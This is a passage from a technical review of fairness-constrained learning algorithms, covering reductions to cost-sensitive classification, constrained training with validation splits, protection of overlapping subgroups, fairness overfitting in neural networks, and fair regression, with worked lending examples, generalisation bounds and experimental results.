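The grid also becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. With four groups, demographic parity needs three dimensions and equalized odds needs six. At 50 values per dimension, demographic parity takes 125,000 calls to the learner and equalized odds takes about 16 billion. The randomized classifier can still be simple, because a mixture of at most two rules can reach any point on the best trade-off curve between error and unfairness.

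### What the experiments found

Agarwal and colleagues tested both reductions on four data sets, with three quarters of each for training and one quarter for testing.

| Data set | Examples | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | sex; also sex and race combined |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffending | race |
| Law school | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | race |
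| Dutch census | 60,420 | prestigious occupation | sex |

For each data set, they measured test error and the largest violation under demographic parity and under equalized odds. They compared their method with the post-processing method that Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016, which adjusts a trained classifier's outputs for each group. For demographic parity, they also compared it with two methods by Kamiran and Calders. Reweighting gives examples new weights once, before training, to remove the statistical link between group and label. Relabelling changes the labels of training examples near the decision boundary.

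Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where the relative rise in error was largest. The reductions reached the lowest violations of demographic parity on every data set. Overall, their trade-offs between error and fairness matched or beat those of the competing methods, up to statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left substantial disparity, and relabelling often gave rules that another method beat on both error and fairness. Post-processing brought the disparity down to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error than the reduction had at a similar disparity. Grid search occasionally missed the lowest disparity on the training data, but it performed almost exactly like the full algorithm on the test data. It could not run on the four-group version of Adult.

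The experiments provide little evidence about whether the theorem's constants are realistic. For the roughly 5,900 training examples in COMPAS, the bound allows about nine percentage points of excess error from sampling, even without counting the complexity of the class. The methods differed little in error, so a bound this loose cannot explain or predict the differences. The agreement between training and test results is better evidence that the algorithm generalises on data like these.

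A much larger comparison has since weakened the case for using the reduction for its accuracy. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six tabular data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows, with equalized odds as the constraint. They paired exponentiated gradient, grid search and three other fairness methods with standard learners, and tried 50 random settings of each combination. They then chose group-specific thresholds for the model with the best unconstrained accuracy. At every level of unfairness, the thresholded model was at least as accurate as all the others. Exponentiated gradient was one of the two best remaining fairness methods, but took about ten times as long to train as its base learner.

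Cruz and Hardt argue that more elaborate methods did better in earlier studies because the comparisons were unequal. Researchers usually required post-processing to satisfy the constraint exactly but let competing methods violate it a little, and those methods sometimes started from a better base model. Cruz and Hardt think thresholds succeed because good learners on tabular data already estimate η well. When the estimates are poor, post-processing can be far from optimal, and other researchers have constructed examples of this. Group-specific thresholds also require S for every new applicant, so a bank that does not have S when it makes a decision cannot use them, but it can still use a classifier from the reduction.

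## Constrained training with many groups, separate validation data or convex losses

### When a later correction fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a population on which adjusting the outputs of a trained predictor fails badly. In a lending version, half of all applicants would repay. Sex, coded 0 or 1, matches the repayment label in 95% of cases. A single feature X, such as a past repayment record, matches it in 90%, and X and sex are independent given the label. The rule that approves when X = 1 errs 10% of the time and satisfies equalized odds exactly. The rule that uses only sex errs 5% of the time, and no rule combining sex and X does better, because sex is more reliable whenever they disagree.

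Training for accuracy alone therefore gives a rule that approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A later correction can use only this rule's output and S, which here carry the same information. The correction can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring both, which raises the error to 50%.

The correction fails because a yes-or-no output discards the information in X. If the bank had estimated η instead, it would have found four values, roughly 0.99, 0.68, 0.32 and 0.01, and a separate threshold for each group would recover the rule based on X. But a bank limited to simple models may not be able to estimate η. Suppose it allows only linear predictors with one feature. The one with the lowest squared error uses sex, and the correction again returns a constant, with a squared error of 0.25. The best fair predictor in the same class uses X and has a squared error of 0.09.

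### Training with the constraint, then correcting

Woodworth and colleagues address this example with a procedure that splits the sample in half. On the first half, it picks the rule with the fewest errors among those whose measured true and false positive rates differ between groups by no more than a small tolerance. The tolerance cannot be zero because if, for example, one group has two good payers in the sample and the other has three, their measured approval rates can agree only at 0 or 1. On the second half, the procedure fits four numbers, the probabilities of approval for each combination of the first rule's decision and S. In the lending example, the first step would pick the rule based on X, so the second step would have little to correct.

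Let p be the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, and d the VC dimension of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final rule satisfies

error ≤ error of the best exactly fair rule in the class + C₁√((d + ln(1/δ))/(np)),

unfairness ≤ C₂√(ln(1/δ)/(np)),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A sample of order (d/e² + 1/t²)/p is therefore enough for an excess error of e and an unfairness of t. The fairness bound does not contain d because the second step fits only four numbers, however complicated the first rule is. Going from linear rules on ten features to linear rules on a thousand multiplies the part of the requirement that concerns error by 91 and leaves the part that concerns fairness unchanged. The correction also costs little accuracy if the first step has done its work, since a rule with unfairness t can be made exactly fair for at most t in extra error.

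The second step seems to be needed. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a class of m rules and a population for which the first step alone has at least a 50% chance of returning a rule with unfairness of at least 3 ln((m − 1)/5)/(4np). With np = 200, this is 0.02 for a thousand rules and 0.046 for a million. This lower bound shrinks like 1/n, while the upper bound for the first step shrinks like 1/√n, so they do not settle how much harm a complex class does.

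The sample size required for fairness still depends on p. It has the same order as the sample size at which their statistical test can tell a fair rule from an unfair one, 16 ln(32/δ)/(t²p). By this formula, if the rarest combination makes up 2% of applicants, detecting an unfairness of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 517,000 applicants. The bank also needs S for every new applicant, because the second step uses it.

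The procedure also shares the reduction's computational problem, because its first step minimises the number of errors. The usual remedy is a convex substitute such as the hinge loss, which is zero for a confidently correct score and grows linearly as the score moves the wrong way. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this does not help in the worst case. It can take exponential time to find any predictor that has an unfairness below 1/8 and a hinge loss within 1/8 of that of the best linear predictor whose decisions satisfy equalized odds. The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR, a problem about random logical formulas, is hard.

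The proof embeds a hard classification problem in one group. The other group has only two possible feature values, arranged so that equalized odds forces accurate decisions in the first group too. Any efficient fair learner would then solve the hard problem. Real loan data may be much easier, but a method that runs quickly on every dataset must relax some other requirement.

Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker constraint, "equalized correlations", which requires cov(R, S) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, S) for a score R, group S and label Y. For linear predictors this is a single linear equation, so training stays convex. It is equivalent to equalized odds for linear predictors when features, group and label are jointly Gaussian. A yes-or-no label is never Gaussian, so a lender predicting one can't rely on that equivalence and is guaranteed only the covariance condition.

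### A convex replacement and what it leaves out

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, also switch to a convex problem, and they give a way to measure how much fairness is lost by doing so. Their predictor is a score f(x), and the bank approves when it is positive. They define unfairness as the difference between the two groups' average losses among people with a positive label. If the loss counts wrong decisions, this is the equal-opportunity gap.

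Their theorem concerns the original problem, before any convex replacement. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, measured and true average losses on n examples differ by at most B(n) for all predictors in the class at once. Let n₁⁺ and n₀⁺ be the numbers of good payers in the two groups, and loosen the cap on the sample to ε + B(n₁⁺) + B(n₀⁺). With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the best predictor on the sample then satisfies

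risk ≤ risk of the best fair predictor in the class + 2B(n),

unfairness ≤ ε + 2[B(n₁⁺) + B(n₀⁺)].

As in the reduction, the factors of two arise because the argument goes from the population to the sample and back. For example, with 10,000 applicants, including 4,000 good payers in one group and 1,000 in the other, and a total failure probability of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives B(n) ≈ 1.66/√n even for a class with a single rule. The theorem's bounds are then 0.033 on excess error and 0.16 on unfairness above the cap, and both are larger for any class used in practice.

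Minimising wrong decisions under this constraint is not a convex problem, so Donini and colleagues solve a different one, with the hinge loss for the errors and a linear loss for the constraint. The new constraint caps half the difference between the two groups' average scores among good payers. Equal average scores do not imply equal approval rates. Suppose every good payer in one group scores 0.2, while in the other group half score 1.4 and half score −1. Both averages are 0.2, so the constraint holds exactly, but the bank approves all the good payers in the first group and half in the second.

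Their Proposition 1 bounds this discrepancy. With approval coded as +1 and refusal as −1, each group has a distance between its good payers' average decision and their average score. Δ is half the sum of the two groups' distances, and the measured equal-opportunity gap is at most the linear gap plus Δ. In the example, the distances are 0.8 and 0.2, so Δ is 0.5, which equals the gap. A user can compute Δ after training, and Donini and colleagues report that it was small in their experiments.

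The guarantee on accuracy is weaker. The hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate on the same data, so a low hinge loss implies few errors. But the proposition does not bound how much less accurate the convex solution can be than the best classifier under equal opportunity, which is presumably the benchmark users care about.

For linear models with a cap of zero, the constraint is equivalent to preprocessing the features. If good payers in the two groups differ on average by 2 units of income and 1 unit of savings, the bank can replace these two features with savings minus half of income, which has the same average in both groups. Any linear model trained on the new features satisfies the linear constraint on the sample.

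Donini and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, after excluding those on which an ordinary support vector machine was already close to fair. With nonlinear models and S among the features, the method reduced equal-opportunity gaps on test data from 0.12–0.45 to 0.01–0.07, and accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the framework and its risk and fairness bounds to several other definitions of fairness and to numerical outcomes.

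### One data set for the loss, another for the constraints

The fairness bounds for Donini and colleagues' method and for the reduction both get worse as the class of rules gets richer. In both methods, the same applicants determine which rule the algorithm picks and whether that rule looks fair. Woodworth and colleagues avoid this by using a second sample, which works only because four numbers are enough to repair equalized odds.

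Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, extend the idea to any constraint on an average. They keep the game between a classifier player and a multiplier player but give the players different data. The classifier player trains the model on a training set at the current multipliers, and the multiplier player adjusts the multipliers based on violations on a separate validation set. Because the game is then no longer zero-sum, the paper uses a different algorithm for the multipliers, with a stronger regret guarantee.

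To see why the model's complexity drops out, imagine a finite grid of multiplier settings. The training set alone determines one model for each setting. However large a network is, the validation set then only helps to choose among as many models as the grid has points, and the bound for a finite list of rules applies. For m constraints, the logarithm of the number of grid points grows in proportion to m. With n′ validation examples, the population violation of every constraint is within

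b √((m ln(10b′/ν) + ln(2m/δ))/(2n′))

of the violation on the validation set, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here b is the range of the constraint's loss, b′ is a bound on the size of all the losses, and ν is the optimisation tolerance.

The size of the smallest group affects the bound through b. For demographic parity with a group that makes up 20% of applicants, approving a member of that group adds 1/0.2 − 1 = 4 to the constraint's loss, and approving anyone else subtracts 1, so b is 5. With four constraints, b′ = 5, ν = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is 0.31. It is the same for logistic regression and a network with a billion weights, but it is too loose to be of much use. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 196,000 validation examples.

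The complexity of the model class still affects the bound on excess error, which depends on how well the class generalises from the training set. It also affects whether the constraint violations are small. The formula above guarantees only that violations on the population are close to those on the validation set, which could be large. To prove that they are small, Cotter and colleagues assume that some model in the class satisfies every constraint by a margin, and that the training set is large enough for the class relative to that margin. A bank with too little training data for its network may therefore fail to get a fair model, but it will see the failure on the validation set.

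The grid-based algorithm needs a learner that solves each weighted problem almost perfectly. A second version uses gradient descent and has a similar guarantee, but it requires strongly convex losses, which rules out neural networks. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used simplified versions with no guarantee. They compared training on all the data with splitting it in half between the two players. The table gives test results for one of the two simplified algorithms, averaged over 100 splits. A negative violation means the model was within the limit.

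| Data set | Model | Error, shared data | Violation, shared data | Error, split data | Violation, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | linear | 17.3% | 0.022 | 19.9% | −0.008 |
| Matching business listings | lattice | 22.2% | 0.073 | 22.1% | 0.072 |
| Adult | neural network | 15.6% | 0.011 | 16.9% | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 35.3% | 0.038 | 37.8% | 0.004 |

Splitting reduced the violation on three of the four data sets but raised the error on those three by one to three percentage points. Some increase is expected when the model trains on half as many examples.

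### Many overlapping groups

The methods so far protect a short list of groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that a rule can be fair to every group on the list and very unfair to their combinations. Suppose a bank has 400 applicants and approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
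| White | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The rule satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, but Black women have a 20% chance of approval and Black men an 80% chance.

The obvious remedy is to protect the combinations too, but their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Protecting every possible set of people is hopeless, since any imperfect rule is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect a family G of groups that a simple function of the protected attributes can define, such as all combinations of attributes or all linear thresholds. For parity, they require that every group g in G satisfy

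P(g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

For Black women in the table, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Kearns and colleagues also give a version for false positive rates, where P(g) is the share of the population that is in g and has a negative label.

Multiplying by the group's share makes it possible to check the requirement on a sample, but it also protects small groups less. If a bank approves half of its applicants, it can refuse everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and the weighted violation would be only 0.005.

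With this measure, protecting many groups requires only modestly more data. On n examples, the measured unfairness of every rule in H toward every group in G is within an error of order √((VC(H) + VC(G)) ln n / n) of its true value, so the data needed grows with the sum of the two VC dimensions. In their experiment, the rules are linear in 122 features and the groups are linear thresholds on 18 of those, so the VC dimensions are 123 and 19. Protecting infinitely many groups therefore takes about 15% more data than protecting none, if we ignore logarithms and constants.

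The computational burden is much greater. For a rule that approves half of all applicants, finding an unfair group is the same problem as predicting the rule's decisions from the protected attributes. In the table, the prediction "refused if a Black woman, approved otherwise" is right for 80 Black women and 180 other applicants, or 65% of the total. That is 0.15 better than a coin toss, exactly twice the group's unfairness of 0.075. The same relation holds for every group, so an auditor who can find unfair groups can also find predictors that beat guessing, and vice versa.

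Learning theorists call this prediction task weak agnostic learning. The learner must beat guessing whenever some function in the class beats it by a given margin, without assuming that any function in the class is perfect. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm does this for every population, even for simple combinations of attributes or linear thresholds. But ordinary learning software often works well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues conclude that it can serve as an auditor wherever it does. An unfair group may still exist, however, if the software finds none.

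For training, they set up a game like the one in the exponentiated-gradient algorithm. That algorithm keeps a score for every constraint, which is impossible with so many groups. Their auditor instead runs a cost-sensitive learning algorithm on the protected attributes to find the group with the largest violation, and puts the whole penalty on that group. The other player, the learner, adds random noise to each applicant's costs before it looks for the best rule, which keeps its regret low. If both players' calls to the cost-sensitive learning algorithm return exact solutions, the game reaches an approximately optimal randomised classifier in polynomial time. The proof uses 4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds. For the 1,994 records in their experiment, with ν and δ both 0.05, this is about 105 million rounds, each with many calls to the cost-sensitive learning algorithm.

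For the experiment, Kearns and colleagues switched to fictitious play, in which each player gives the best reply to the other's average play so far. This is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, but most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The task was to predict which US communities are among the 30% with the most violent crime, with fairness in false positive rates. The error ranged from 21%, with no unfairness that the auditor could find, to 12%, with an unfairness of 0.025. At that level, a group's false positive rate could still differ from the overall rate by 0.25 if its low-crime communities made up a tenth of all communities. All of this was measured on the training data, so the experiment shows that the game can work but not whether its results generalise.

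### Networks that fit their training labels perfectly

A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly. Its true positive rate is then 1 and its false positive rate 0 in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds on the sample. Its training error is also zero, so no other network can do better in constrained training. But we can't infer from this that the network will satisfy equalized odds on new applicants. Demographic parity is different because a perfect fit usually violates it.

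*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding fairness constraints to such networks can increase unfairness on test data. In one case on chest X-rays, the constraint did carry over to test data, but it made performance more equal by sex and less equal by age. Using a holdout set to optimise fairness did not solve the problem. This is consistent with the theorem of Cotter and colleagues, which applies when the validation set influences only a few multipliers. A network can also overfit a holdout set that influences all its weights.

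In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in image classifiers trained on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. The difference between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for the error rate. Their remedy uses each example's margin, the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label, which can still vary after every example is classified correctly. Their informally stated theorem gives an upper bound on test error plus a multiple of the equalized-odds violation. The bound is a sum of terms of the form 1/(margin × √(number of examples)), one for each label and one for each combination of group and label, so rare combinations need larger margins.

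If the total margin to share between two labels is fixed, the bound is smallest when each label's margin is proportional to ñ^(−1/4). The adjusted sample size ñ satisfies

1/√ñ = 1/√(examples with the label) + w Σ 1/√(examples with the label in each group).

Suppose w = 1 and two labels have 10,000 examples each. One label's examples are split evenly between two groups, and the other's are split into 9,900 and 100. The adjusted sizes are about 680 and 70, so the uneven label should have a margin about 1.8 times as large. LDAM, an earlier method that uses only the number of examples per label, would give both labels the same margin.

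FIFA subtracts the desired margin from the correct label's score before computing the loss, and it subtracts an additional, tuned amount for the smaller group within each label. Examples that the network classifies correctly by only a narrow margin therefore still add to the loss. The method needs S only during training, and it works inside other fairness algorithms.

Deng and colleagues combined it with grid search over multipliers to predict blond hair on CelebA, with sex as the protected attribute. These are the equalized-odds violations on test data:

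| Fairness tolerance | Grid search alone | With LDAM | With FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.3% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 17.9% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 26.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The improvement came with a higher error rate. Deng and colleagues also report a combined loss, which is the average of this violation and the error rate balanced across labels. At a tolerance of 0.01, the reported figures imply a balanced error of about 10.7% with FIFA and 7.7% with grid search alone.

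They chose every method's settings by its results on the test data. This probably favours FIFA, which has more settings to tune, although its advantage persisted when they repeated the chosen configurations 20 times. Grid search alone also left a violation of 6.7% on the training data at the lowest tolerance, so these networks did not fit every label, although the theory assumes they do. For logistic regression, FIFA reduced the test violation on Adult from 6.7% to 2.8% at the same tolerance but made almost no difference on the Dutch census data.

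Other evidence suggests that the problem is common but not universal. *Equal Improvability* (2022) reports no overfitting of its fairness constraint in an over-parameterised network on German credit data, but it uses a different definition of fairness. Laakom and colleagues, who did see overfitting on COMPAS, have a version of their information-based bound for large networks. They suppose that examples come in pairs and that a coin toss decides which member of each pair the network trains on. The bound depends on how much one can infer about the tosses from the trained model, and it can stay informative even for a network that can fit any labels.

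## Reducing fair regression to classification on a grid

Many institutions use software only to predict a number, such as a grade or a risk of default, and leave the decision to their staff. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extend the reduction to such predictions by turning each number into a series of yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a bank predicts the share of a loan that an applicant will repay, so that the outcome Y and the prediction f(X) are both between 0 and 1. The theory allows any loss between 0 and 1 that changes by no more than the sum of the changes in the outcome y and the prediction u. Examples are half the squared error, (y − u)²/2, and a rescaled logistic loss. A lender that predicts something unbounded, such as income, has to clip it first, and the guarantee then applies only to the clipped values. Risk is the expected loss on a new applicant. The benchmark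 is the randomised predictor with the lowest risk among those that draw from a chosen class F of regressors and respect the caps on unfairness.

### One constraint for every cut-off

For yes-or-no decisions, demographic parity compares one approval rate per group. For scores it compares whole distributions, which takes a constraint at every threshold z:

|P(f(X) ≥ z | S = s) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ εₛ for every group s and every z between 0 and 1.

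The largest value of the left-hand side over all z is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the scores of group s and the scores of everyone. This distance is zero for every group exactly when demographic parity holds.

A score that meets these constraints stays fair under any cut-off. If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, the approval rate in group s is P(f(X) ≥ 0.6 | S = s), and the constraint at z = 0.6 keeps it within εₛ of the overall rate. The bank can later raise the cut-off to 0.7 without retraining. A constraint at a single cut-off would not guarantee fairness at others, since 40% of both groups might reach 0.6 while 30% of one group and 10% of the other reach 0.7. The guarantee assumes that the bank decides only by applying a fixed cut-off to the score. If loan officers combine the score with their own impressions, a group's approval rate can differ from the overall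 rate by much more than εₛ.

The measure also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. If every man scores 0.50 and every woman 0.51, all the women and none of the men pass a cut-off between those scores, so the distance between the groups' distributions is 1, the largest possible.

### From one prediction to N answers

An algorithm cannot keep a separate multiplier for each of infinitely many thresholds, so Agarwal, Dudík and Wu round every prediction down to a multiple of 1/N. Then N constraints per group, one at each of 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, cover every threshold.

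To limit the effect on accuracy, they compute the loss at the midpoint of each interval and round the labels to a similar grid. Prediction and label then each move by at most 1/(2N), so the loss changes by at most 1/N. Their Theorem 1 bounds the loss added by rounding at 1/N, relative to the best unrounded fair predictor. Applying the inequality to both predictors in that comparison gives 2/N, which is safer and leaves the rates unchanged. With N = 40, even 1/N is 0.025, which is large for half the squared error, since a prediction that misses by 0.2 has a loss of only 0.02. The usual effect is much smaller than the bound. For example, moving that prediction another 0.025 away from the label adds about 0.005.

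Each regressor f now becomes a family of threshold classifiers, one for each z on the grid, which answer 1 if f(x) ≥ z and 0 otherwise. The cost of answering 1 is

c(y, z) = N [ℓ(y, z + 1/(2N)) − ℓ(y, z − 1/(2N))],

or N times the change in loss when the prediction moves up past z. For half the squared error this is simply z − y, except at z = 1, where the prediction has no room to move a full step.

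Suppose N = 4 and an applicant repays 0.625 of the loan. The second column of the table lists the accuracy costs at the four thresholds. A prediction of 0.8 rounds down to 0.75, so the answers are yes at the first three thresholds and no at the fourth. The costs of the three yeses add up to −0.375, and a quarter of this is −0.094. Adding 0.125, the loss of a predictor that answers no everywhere, gives 0.031. This is exactly the rounded regression loss, which is half the squared distance between 0.625 and 0.875, the midpoint of the interval from 0.75 to 1.

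The reduction handles fairness as it did in classification, but the multiplier game now has two multipliers for each group and threshold z, one for too many members of the group reaching z and one for too few. If λₛ,z is the first minus the second and pₛ is the group's share of the sample, the cost of a yes rises by N λₛ,z/pₛ minus N times the sum of λ at z over all groups. Suppose N = 4, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, too few members of the smaller group reach 0.75, and the values of λ at that threshold are 0.02 for the larger group and −0.02 for the smaller. These values sum to zero, so the cost rises by 4 × 0.02/0.8 = 0.1 in the larger group and falls by 4 × 0.02/0.2 = 0.4 in the smaller.

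| Threshold z | Cost of a yes, accuracy only | Same applicant in the larger group | Same applicant in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.225 | −0.275 |
| 1.00 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 |

The rounded prediction with the lowest cost for this applicant is 0.5 if they belong to the larger group and 0.75 if they belong to the smaller one. A cost-sensitive learner receives all four rows for every applicant, with the threshold as an extra feature, and searches for the regressor with the lowest total cost. It cannot choose an applicant's four answers independently, because a score that reaches 0.75 also reaches 0.5.

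The bank has to use the rounded score. If every man scores 0.501 and every woman 0.509, rounding to a grid of 40 gives both groups 0.5 and removes the disparity, but a cut-off of 0.505 on the original scores would separate the groups completely. Such cases may be rare. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, measured disparity both on a similar grid and at every possible cut-off, and found that the two measurements were close on law school and crime data.

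### The guarantee

Theorem 2 keeps the assumptions and settings of the classification theorem, including a learner that always returns the best answer. The complexity that must shrink like n^(−κ) is now that of the threshold classifiers, and the grid size N grows like n^κ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned predictor Q̂ then satisfies

risk of Q̂ ≤ risk of the best fair randomised predictor + Õ(n^(−κ)),

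violation for group s ≤ εₛ + Õ(nₛ^(−κ)), at every threshold at once,

where Õ omits constants and logarithms. These are the rates of the classification theorem. With κ = 1/2, a bank with 10,000 applicants would use about 100 grid points.

The proof applies the 2018 analysis to the grid and then adds the rounding error. Controlling many thresholds weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the bound depends on their number only through a logarithm. In the earlier example with 2,000 people in the smaller group, sampling adds about 0.29 to the permitted violation for 100 thresholds, compared with 0.23 for one. Computation also grows slowly. With B and ν as in that example, a grid of 40 raises the worst case to 81 million rounds, about three times the figure for classification.

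The complexity in the fairness bound is that of the threshold classifiers, which may far exceed that of the regressors. Consider a class containing every possible assignment of the scores 0.499 and 0.501. As regressors these are nearly constant, so they can hardly follow random signs, and their average loss on a sample is close to that on the population. But a cut-off at 0.5 turns them into the class of all possible rules, which can fit any sample perfectly and be arbitrarily unfair outside it. A tiny change in score barely affects the loss but can reverse a decision. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu note that the risk bound can use the smaller complexity of F, but they believe the larger one is unavoidable for fairness. The distinction matters little for well-behaved classes. For example, linear scores on ten features give threshold classifiers with a VC dimension of 11, the same as ordinary linear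 rules.

### Three ways to run the learner

The classification version multiplies the number of examples by N, so 1,000 applicants and 40 thresholds make 40,000 examples. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu propose two shortcuts. Both add up each applicant's costs, as in the table, to find the prediction with the lowest total cost, and use that prediction as a new target. The least-squares version fits an ordinary regression to these targets. The matched-loss version uses the loss from the original problem. For logistic loss, it includes each applicant twice, with labels 1 and 0, and weights the copies so that predicting the target minimizes the loss.

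They timed single calls on 1,000 law school records:

| Version | Examples given to the learner | Linear model | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | nN | 18.9 s | not timed |
| Least squares | n | 3.5 s | 3.6 s |
| Matched loss (logistic) | 2n | 3.6 s | 3.7 s |

Both shortcuts are heuristics that Theorem 2 does not cover, because they keep only the location of the lowest cost and discard the rest of the cost curve. For the applicant from the smaller group, predicting 1 instead of 0.75 raises the average cost by 0.039, and predicting 0.5 raises it by 0.069, but least squares penalises both errors equally. The theorem covers the classification version only if the learner is exact. In the experiments, that version minimised a hinge loss instead of the true cost, so the theorem does not strictly cover any of the reported runs.

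### Capping each group's error instead

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu also treat a different definition of fairness, bounded group loss. It requires the expected loss in every group s to stay below a level ζₛ:

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | S = s] ≤ ζₛ.

This reduction needs no grid because the constraints use the same loss as the objective. If the cap for group s has multiplier λₛ and the group makes up a fraction pₛ of the sample, each of its members gets weight 1 + λₛ/pₛ. For example, if a group makes up 20% of the sample and its multiplier is 0.1, its members get weight 1.5. Any regression software that accepts weights can then fit the model.

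Theorem 3 gives the same rates as Theorem 2, n^(−κ) for risk and nₛ^(−κ) for each group's excess over its cap, but now they depend only on the complexity of F. It must also allow for the possibility that no predictor in the class meets the caps on loss. This problem doesn't arise with parity, because a constant prediction always satisfies it. For example, if one group's repayments have a variance of 0.04 among people with identical features, no prediction can bring that group's loss below 0.02, so a cap of 0.015 is impossible to meet.

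The algorithm therefore checks its final mixture against the loosened caps and returns "null" if any group's loss exceeds its cap by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. With probability at least 1 − δ, a null means that no randomised predictor from the class meets the original caps. However, the algorithm may also return a predictor when the caps are impossible to meet. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the check allows an excess of 0.102. Predicting 0.5 for everyone never has a loss above 0.125, so B must be much larger for the check to detect anything. Users should also look at the group losses directly, whatever the value of B.

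Parity does not require accuracy, so if a group's outcomes are hard to predict, a bank could satisfy it by giving that group random scores drawn from the other group's distribution. Bounded group loss rules this out if the cap on loss is tight enough, but it allows the group much lower scores as long as they are accurate.

Capping each group's loss also differs from requiring equal losses. Suppose the best achievable loss is 0.01 in one group and 0.03 in the other. To equalize the losses, the bank would have to make worse predictions for the first group. A cap of 0.03 doesn't require this. A cap of 0.02 is infeasible, from which the bank can infer that its data or features for the second group are inadequate. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu recommend collecting more data on such a group or finding more informative features. But more data helps only if the learner has too few examples. If the loss is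 high because outcomes vary among people with identical features, only new features can lower it.

*Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* (2023) points out that, under bounded group loss, the whole problem is convex when the group losses are convex in the model's parameters, as for linear least squares, so a standard solver can replace the game. Requiring equal losses makes the problem non-convex even then. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) studies the closely related aim of minimising the worst group's error, and its bound on the gap between sample and population again depends on the size of the smallest group. Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, prove convergence and fairness guarantees for federated learning, where many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Fairlearn includes a grid-search version for regression.

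### Experiments and later comparisons

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu tested only the parity algorithm. They used half of each data set for training and half for testing, with a grid of size 40. The models predicted the probability of a high income on Adult, grades on the law school data, and the rate of violent crime on Communities and Crime. The protected attribute was sex on Adult and race on the other two. They also drew samples of 2,000 from the two larger data sets, partly because the classification version was too slow to run on the full sets.

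All versions of the reduction cut disparity substantially with little increase in loss, except on the crime data, where loss increased more. In predicting grades and crime rates, the reduction did better than a linear model whose predictions are uncorrelated with race. This is to be expected, because uncorrelated predictions can still have very different distributions across racial groups.

On Adult, the 2018 reduction for classification surprisingly had a slightly better trade-off between loss and disparity across all cut-offs than the newer method. This was true of its logistic scores, even though it constrains approval rates at only one cut-off. The difference was statistically significant only on the full data set, where Agarwal, Dudík and Wu ran just the two heuristic versions of the newer method. They attribute the difference to the heuristics. The result therefore does not count against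 the theorem, but a user with a logistic model had little reason to prefer the newer method.

Deza and colleagues found that the grid also helps with classification itself. When they constrained a logistic model at one cut-off, many scores ended up very close to it, so small changes in the features reversed decisions and the model was less fair on test data. Adding artificial thresholds on either side pushed scores away from the cut-off. In their experiment on CelebA photographs, this made models fairer on test data, even though only the original cut-off mattered.

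The reduction's main weakness is that it is slow. Finding the best single linear model under a parity cap is NP-hard even with one threshold, so Deza and colleagues solved a convex approximation instead. On the full law school data, the approximation took 56 seconds on average, compared with 1,417 for the reduction, and its accuracy on test data was competitive. It could not reach the lowest levels of disparity, for which they needed a slower search starting from its solution. They also found that the reduction's mixtures gave high probability to accurate but less fair models and low probability to fair but inaccurate ones. An applicant's score may therefore depend on which kind of model is drawn at random.

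Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, call the 2019 algorithm the apparent gold standard for building parity into training, but object that it is slow and assumes perfect learners. They keep the grid but drop the repeated training. Their method estimates the regression function and each person's probability of belonging to each group, then uses T unlabelled examples to adjust the predictions. Excess risk and parity violations shrink like 1/√T, apart from the errors in the two estimates. On the crime data, training took about 6 seconds per fairness level, while the reduction took 199 seconds on the same labelled examples, and the results were at least competitive.

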